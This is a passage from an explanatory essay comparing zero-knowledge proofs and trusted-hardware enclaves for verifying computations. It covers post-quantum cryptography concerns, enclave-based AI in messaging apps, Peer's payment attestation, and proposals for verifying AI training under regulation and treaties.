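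Defenders of proofs can reply that outsiders can inspect a circuit but not a vendor's secure hardware, and that an honest prover can prove its old answers again after a repair. These are real advantages, although years of inspection did not protect Orchard.

A newer doubt is whether the cryptography itself is secure. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use, but the details remain secret. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list of algorithms the NSA told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography.

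In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less confident about this. The advisory still permits a larger curve and long RSA keys, but the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified those, so their inclusion may not reflect a new attack. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that US agencies say there is no immediate and widespread threat. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists and also see "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

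If Valsorda is right, attackers could forge both hardware attestations and some proofs. Intel signs its attestation reports using a 256-bit curve, so an attacker could calculate a machine's private key from its public key without physical access to the machine. AMD and Amazon use a 384-bit curve, which Valsorda thinks might be an adequate stopgap. Groth16 and KZG use pairings, so an attacker could recover their setup secrets from the public parameters and forge a proof of any statement. Sable and other systems that rely only on hashes would not be vulnerable to these attacks.

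Proofs would be easier to repair than trusted hardware. A developer can replace one proof system with another in software, although everyone then needs a new verifier. Attestation on trusted hardware starts from hardware roots of trust, which are keys and checks built into the device. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warns that the algorithms in these roots "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". Some owners may therefore have to buy new machines.

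Trusted hardware and proofs also differ in how well they protect old secrets. The investor or the fund encrypts data to an enclave's public key, usually an elliptic-curve key, so an eavesdropper can record the traffic today and decrypt it once an attack on the curve exists. A Groth16 proof contains no information about the hidden data, so someone who broke its curve could forge new proofs but could not extract the fund's positions from old ones.

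Anthropic published a separate result that week about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) explains that it is a theoretical finding about impractically large keys. It is not a reason to postpone the move to those standards.

### Privacy from the verifier and privacy from the host

A proof that a program ran correctly doesn't restrict who can read the program's input, which may matter more to the relying party. For example, a woman who asks an agent on a company's server about her symptoms would like the right model to answer, but she may care much more about who reads her question.

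Zero-knowledge limits only what the verifier learns. With $x$ for the public input, $w$ for the private data, $y$ for the result and $\pi$ for the proof, the two sides hold

$$\text{prover: } (x, w, y, \pi) \qquad\qquad \text{verifier: } (x, y, \pi)$$

The prover needs $w$ to compute $\pi$, so if the company makes the proof, it must have the patient's symptoms. The proof then hides them only from the patient, who already knows them.

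Whether a zero-knowledge proof gives the privacy needed therefore depends on whose data it is. The fund owns the positions and is both host and prover. It wants to hide them from the investor, which the proof does. The patient owns her data, but someone else runs the host, so she needs privacy from the host.

She would have it if her own device made the proof, because $w$ would never leave the device. This works for small computations, and a phone can prove that a web page contains a certain payment. But a phone can't run a model with 400 billion weights, much less prove its output, and a company with a closed model would not send her the weights.

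Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation also let a server compute on data it cannot read. Schneier calls these techniques expensive and esoteric, and notes that without them a cloud server needs the unencrypted data to do anything useful. So for now, an enclave is the only practical way to keep a prompt secret from the host of a large model.

The amount of computation proofs require makes this worse, because people who can't make a proof themselves may hand the job, and their data, to somebody with bigger computers. Oasis' *Five Verification Methods for AI Agents* raises this problem. Oasis sells an enclave framework, and it also says that proofs are unrealistic for anything but the simplest examples. That is no longer true after Sable and FlashProve, but the privacy problem will remain even if provers get faster.

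### Peer's move to an enclave

In 2026, Peer, which runs a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, gave up a design in which the user's own device made the proof. A buyer pays through an existing payment service, and a program on a blockchain releases the cryptocurrency once it has evidence of the payment.

In the old design, the buyer's device held the encrypted session with the payment service, and an attestor run by Peer saw only the encrypted traffic. The device decrypted the reply and proved that it contained the right payment, without revealing the rest of the page. The attestor then signed a statement for the blockchain program to check. The process took about thirty seconds.

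In the new design, an extension on the buyer's device encrypts her session token, the credential that keeps her logged in, with the public key of an AWS Nitro enclave. The enclave itself uses the token to fetch the payment record, reads the whole reply, compares it with the expected payment and signs the result. This takes less than a second.

Peer argues that the change improves both speed and integrity. In the old system Peer alone held the attestor's signing key, so one dishonest or hacked operator could have certified a payment that never happened. Now only code that Amazon has attested can obtain the key. Peer also says that the enclave stores nothing and holds the credential for about a second, and that its "privacy guarantees are identical" to those of the old system.

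TLSNotary agrees about integrity, because a blockchain program can't take part in a web session and in either design has to accept the signature of a party that did. The old system therefore also depended on a secret key, and Peer has moved that key to a more trustworthy holder.

The disagreement is over the word "identical". Previously the credential went only to the service the buyer was logging in to. Now it also goes to somebody else's hardware, and the buyer's privacy depends on the enclave's attestation. If an attacker could forge Amazon's attestation document, the buyer's device would encrypt the credential to the attacker's key, and every check would still pass. A seller would probably notice the missing money from a forged payment, but a stolen credential might go unnoticed for much longer. Peer has said it will publish the enclave's source code, but had not done so when TLSNotary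 wrote, so buyers could not find out what the attested program did with their credentials.

TLSNotary, whose method competes with enclaves, would like Peer to return to that method. It argues that Peer's thirty-second figure came from an older implementation and that its own proxy mode takes less than two seconds. The lower figure is TLSNotary's own benchmark, whereas Peer's came from real use. TLSNotary still accepts that an enclave can be a reasonable choice if speed is essential and the stakes are low.

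TLSNotary, which is generous to Peer on the main point, says that sellers are safer than before and that buyers have given up some privacy for speed. Many buyers would accept that tradeoff when making a small payment. But a session token may expose far more than one payment, and buyers can judge the tradeoff only if Peer tells them about it.

### AI in private messages

The same question arises in messaging apps, where it affects many more people. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, not the company that carries the messages. But an AI feature that summarises a conversation has to read it. WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have all added AI assistants to end-to-end encrypted apps, according to *AI Assistants* by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues.

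In WhatsApp's case, Meta sends the messages to enclaves on its servers. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), a favourable analysis, explains that the system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and that its design prevents Meta's own administrators from accessing the data. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the system before launch, is more cautious. It reports several flaws that compromised the app's privacy, all of which Meta has fixed, and warns that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

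In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), which contrasts the mathematical guarantee of end-to-end encryption with tech companies' claim that enclaves resolve this conflict. The EFF is less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. It also wants apps to give users an accessible way to turn off AI access, and says that AI built into a phone's operating system should not read encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

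dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, who made the case at more length for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, "especially against adversaries as powerful as Meta themselves". The recent attacks support this. AMD doesn't promise to resist somebody who can open the server, and the user is supposed to need no trust in the company that runs it.

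Some people with strong records on privacy disagree. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, is testing Confer, an AI assistant that runs in an enclave and uses open-source software that users can check. He and the EFF can both be right about their own cases. A person who wants help from a large model has to send the question somewhere, and an enclave is clearly better than an ordinary server that keeps a log. A WhatsApp user already has end-to-end encryption and so has more to lose.

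None of this supports replacing enclaves with proofs. If Meta proved that it had used the promised model to summarise a conversation, it would still have read the conversation. The critics propose running the model on the phone or leaving the AI feature out.

### Who pays for the proof, and who waits

How much computation a proof takes depends mostly on what it has to cover. Almost any fund has the computing power to prove that its positions obey a mandate, and this one could also run Sable's proofs, because it makes only a few decisions an hour. Sable's overhead of more than forty times would be ruinous for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but such a company could easily absorb the few per cent that a well-tuned enclave adds.

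Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. The fund can wait overnight for its end-of-quarter compliance proof, but Peer's buyer waits for the result, so thirty seconds was too long. If an agent had to wait for a 92-second Sable proof after each of twenty steps, the proofs would add about half an hour. If it acted first and proved its steps later, the proofs would arrive too late to stop a bad payment.

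Faster provers will reduce these costs, but they won't help with a closed model whose owner declines to prove anything.

### Using both

The most useful designs combine proofs with trusted hardware. TLSNotary suggests that Peer put its old verifier inside the new enclave. The buyer's device would again decrypt the payment page and prove what it contains. The enclave would check the proof and protect the signing key, so Peer could not certify an invented payment. An attacker who broke into the enclave could forge signatures but would find no credentials there.

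For the trading agent, it makes sense to run the model in an enclave and use proofs to show that its orders comply with the mandate. The fund runs an open model on a rented confidential GPU so that the cloud company can't read its strategy. It also computes the compliance proofs in an enclave, since the prover needs the fund's positions. If somebody breaks the isolation, the strategy may leak and the investor can no longer be sure which model chose the trades, but an order outside the mandate still can't get a valid proof.

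This arrangement also addresses Oasis's concern about outsourced proving. A person could rent a stranger's machine to make the proof, relying on the enclave to keep the data secret and on the mathematics to ensure that the result is correct.

The investor could also demand an attestation report and a proof of the same result. Suppose that the chance of a successful forgery is $p_h$ for the hardware and $p_c$ for the proof system. If she accepts a result only when both checks succeed, and the two fail independently, a false result passes with probability

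$$p_h\,p_c$$

If breaking either one is enough, the probability is

$$p_h + p_c - p_h\,p_c$$

With invented values of 5% and 2%, the first formula gives 0.1% and the second gives 6.9%. Designers can end up with the second formula without noticing. They may accept either kind of evidence so that the system keeps running when a vendor revokes a key. Or they may use an enclave for one step and a proof for the next, as VET allows, where a cheat needs to break only the weaker step.

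| Design | What lets a false result pass | What exposes the private data |
|---|---|---|
| Peer's enclave reads the payment page | a broken enclave or forged attestation | the same |
| The enclave only checks a proof from the buyer's device | a broken enclave, or a flaw in the proof system | a flaw in the session's encryption or the proof, or a hacked device |
| Enclave for the model, proof for the mandate | for the choice of model, a broken enclave; for the mandate, a flaw in the proof system | a broken enclave |
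| Attestation and proof of the same result, both required | only a failure of both | a broken enclave |
| Attestation or proof, either accepted | a failure of either | a broken enclave, or a host that makes the proof on an ordinary machine |

Adding a second kind of evidence never makes the data safer by itself. If the fund sends its positions to an enclave for attestation and to an outside company for the proof, a forger would have to defeat both, but a leak at either one would expose the positions. She might therefore get a result that is harder to forge, while the fund's data becomes less secure.

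The multiplication also fails if the two kinds of evidence share a weakness. For example, the enclave and the prover may run the same badly drafted policy or code from the same faulty compiler. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, one discovery would undermine both an Intel report and a Groth16 proof. A hash-based proof of a separately written program would complement the hardware much better.

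### Auditors, regulators and treaty partners

Governments and auditors have powers that the investor lacks, and these change what evidence they can accept.

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement may read the fund's positions, so she doesn't need proofs to be zero-knowledge. She can compare the agent's record with the broker's, rerun an open model and visit the server room. Attestation reports would save her a lot of work, and proofs would let her check every decision instead of a sample. She could accept either as part of an audit, but she should accept an attestation only if she knows where the machine is and that the fund, which she is auditing, can't open it.

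A regulator has to set one rule for many firms, some of them dishonest, and may need to revisit the evidence years later. It can require firms to keep the data behind their commitments, so that it can demand new proofs if somebody finds a flaw in the old circuit. It can also accept attestations only from listed processors in independent data centres, send inspectors, and punish false statements. Imperfect hardware may be good enough for a regulator with these powers.

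Regulators of advanced AI currently have much weaker evidence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), enforcement depends on what developers report about themselves.

Verification is hardest for a treaty partner. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of AI models, and one inspects the other's data centres. The inspected state owns the chips, controls the building and can let its engineers work on breaking the chips' protections for as long as it likes. It has the kind of physical access that Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against, and far better equipment than academic researchers have. An attestation report from its machines is worth little unless the inspectors also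 control access to them.

The inspected state may also distrust the hardware, because only a few companies make the relevant chips and a government may be able to give those companies secret orders. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this a liability for international verification, where trust can't depend on any single firm's supply chain. Requiring reports from two manufacturers would make secret orders harder to use. It would protect less against the state that holds the machines, since the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel's and AMD's hardware.

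Enclaves can still help here, because a monitoring program inside one could examine a secret workload and report to the inspectors only whether it broke the agreed limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the motivation for this compelling, but notes that many people in AI governance dismiss enclaves as hopeless for treaties. Enclaves could be useful if the inspectors supplied the machines, sealed them, and watched them continuously, but the inspected state would then worry about what else those machines were doing.

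Proofs fit a treaty unusually well, because the confidentiality objection mostly disappears. The inspected state would prove facts about its own models while hiding the models from foreigners, just as the fund hides its positions from the investor. However, a proof about one data centre does not reveal a second one that the state never declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to the safeguards on nuclear material, which combine accounting, inspections and environmental sampling. An AI treaty would presumably need a count of chips for the same reason.

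### Proving how a model was trained

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way for a developer to prove that it trained a model as declared, without revealing the data or the design. They present it as an answer to earlier analyses, one of which estimated that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive.

Before training starts, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, the training data and the initial weights:

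$$h = H\big(H(\text{design}) \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(\text{data}) \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(w_0)\big)$$

where each root comes from a Merkle tree and $w_0$ stands for the initial weights. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step and chain the hashes together. Meanwhile a device that belongs to the auditor records hashes of the messages between the computers. Without it, the developer could commit to a training run that never took place.

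Once the developer can no longer change its commitments, the auditor challenges randomly chosen steps. The developer loads the stored weights for each of these steps, repeats the calculation on GPUs and gives the intermediate values to a zkVM. Without repeating the training, the zkVM proves that the values match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the operations on them is correct. It checks the GPU's floating-point arithmetic rather than an integer version of the model, so the developer would only need to change its training to make the results exactly repeatable.

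The developer could also commit in advance to a rule, such as a limit on total compute, and prove during training that the run obeys it. A regulator with a compute threshold for training would want this kind of proof.

| Part of the proposal | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% slower | achieved for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s |
| Hashing of intermediate values | 1.6–3.3% with the current method | hoped to fall to 0.5–1.5% |
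| Repeatable sums when GPUs in one computer share a layer | 64–89% of bandwidth lost with current settings | needs new software |
| Stored weights for 100 steps of a 405-billion-weight model | 81 terabytes | calculated |
| Whole training run | about 2–10% extra cost for the developer | estimated, never tried |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have shown that some of the parts are practical on a small scale. They have not produced proofs for a full training run of a large model, and the 2–10% figure excludes the computation needed to make the proofs. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The central problem is matching the data sent over the network exactly to the values inside the calculation.

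The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. Many of the strongest current models depend on the first two, so even if the design worked fully, a regulator would still have a large gap in coverage.

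Random challenges are also better at detecting violations spread over many steps than violations confined to a few. A developer that far exceeded a computing limit would have to hide a great many steps, so the auditor would have many chances to find one. But 300 challenges would almost certainly miss a few harmful examples slipped into one step out of a million.

The proposal also relies on trusted hardware, because the auditor's recording device has to sit in the developer's building and report accurately. An alternative version uses network cards with signed firmware. These would be easier to install, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider them weaker against a well-resourced opponent. For a treaty, the recording device they prefer is still an improvement on a TEE, because the inspectors can build it themselves and it only has to copy and hash traffic. But the inspected state could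 try to tamper with the device or route messages around it, so somebody would have to guard the cables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this approach is quicker than waiting for chips designed for verification, which they expect to take six to ten years.

### Claims about the physical world

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new British research centre, wants to apply combined evidence to agents that negotiate for companies. It announced itself on 9 November 2026 and has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

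In CCTI's example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are secret. The centre plans to attest data at its source and then use proofs to combine it into evidence that supports the claims without revealing anything else. It hypothesises that agents with such evidence can reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, could not. It has not yet reported results.

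The supplier can keep its records confidential because it would make the proofs itself. Ensuring that the records are true is harder. CCTI says that its system will need no trusted intermediaries, but a proof about carbon emissions can be no more reliable than the meter that measured them. The meter is in the supplier's factory, where the supplier can open it or move it to a cleaner chimney.
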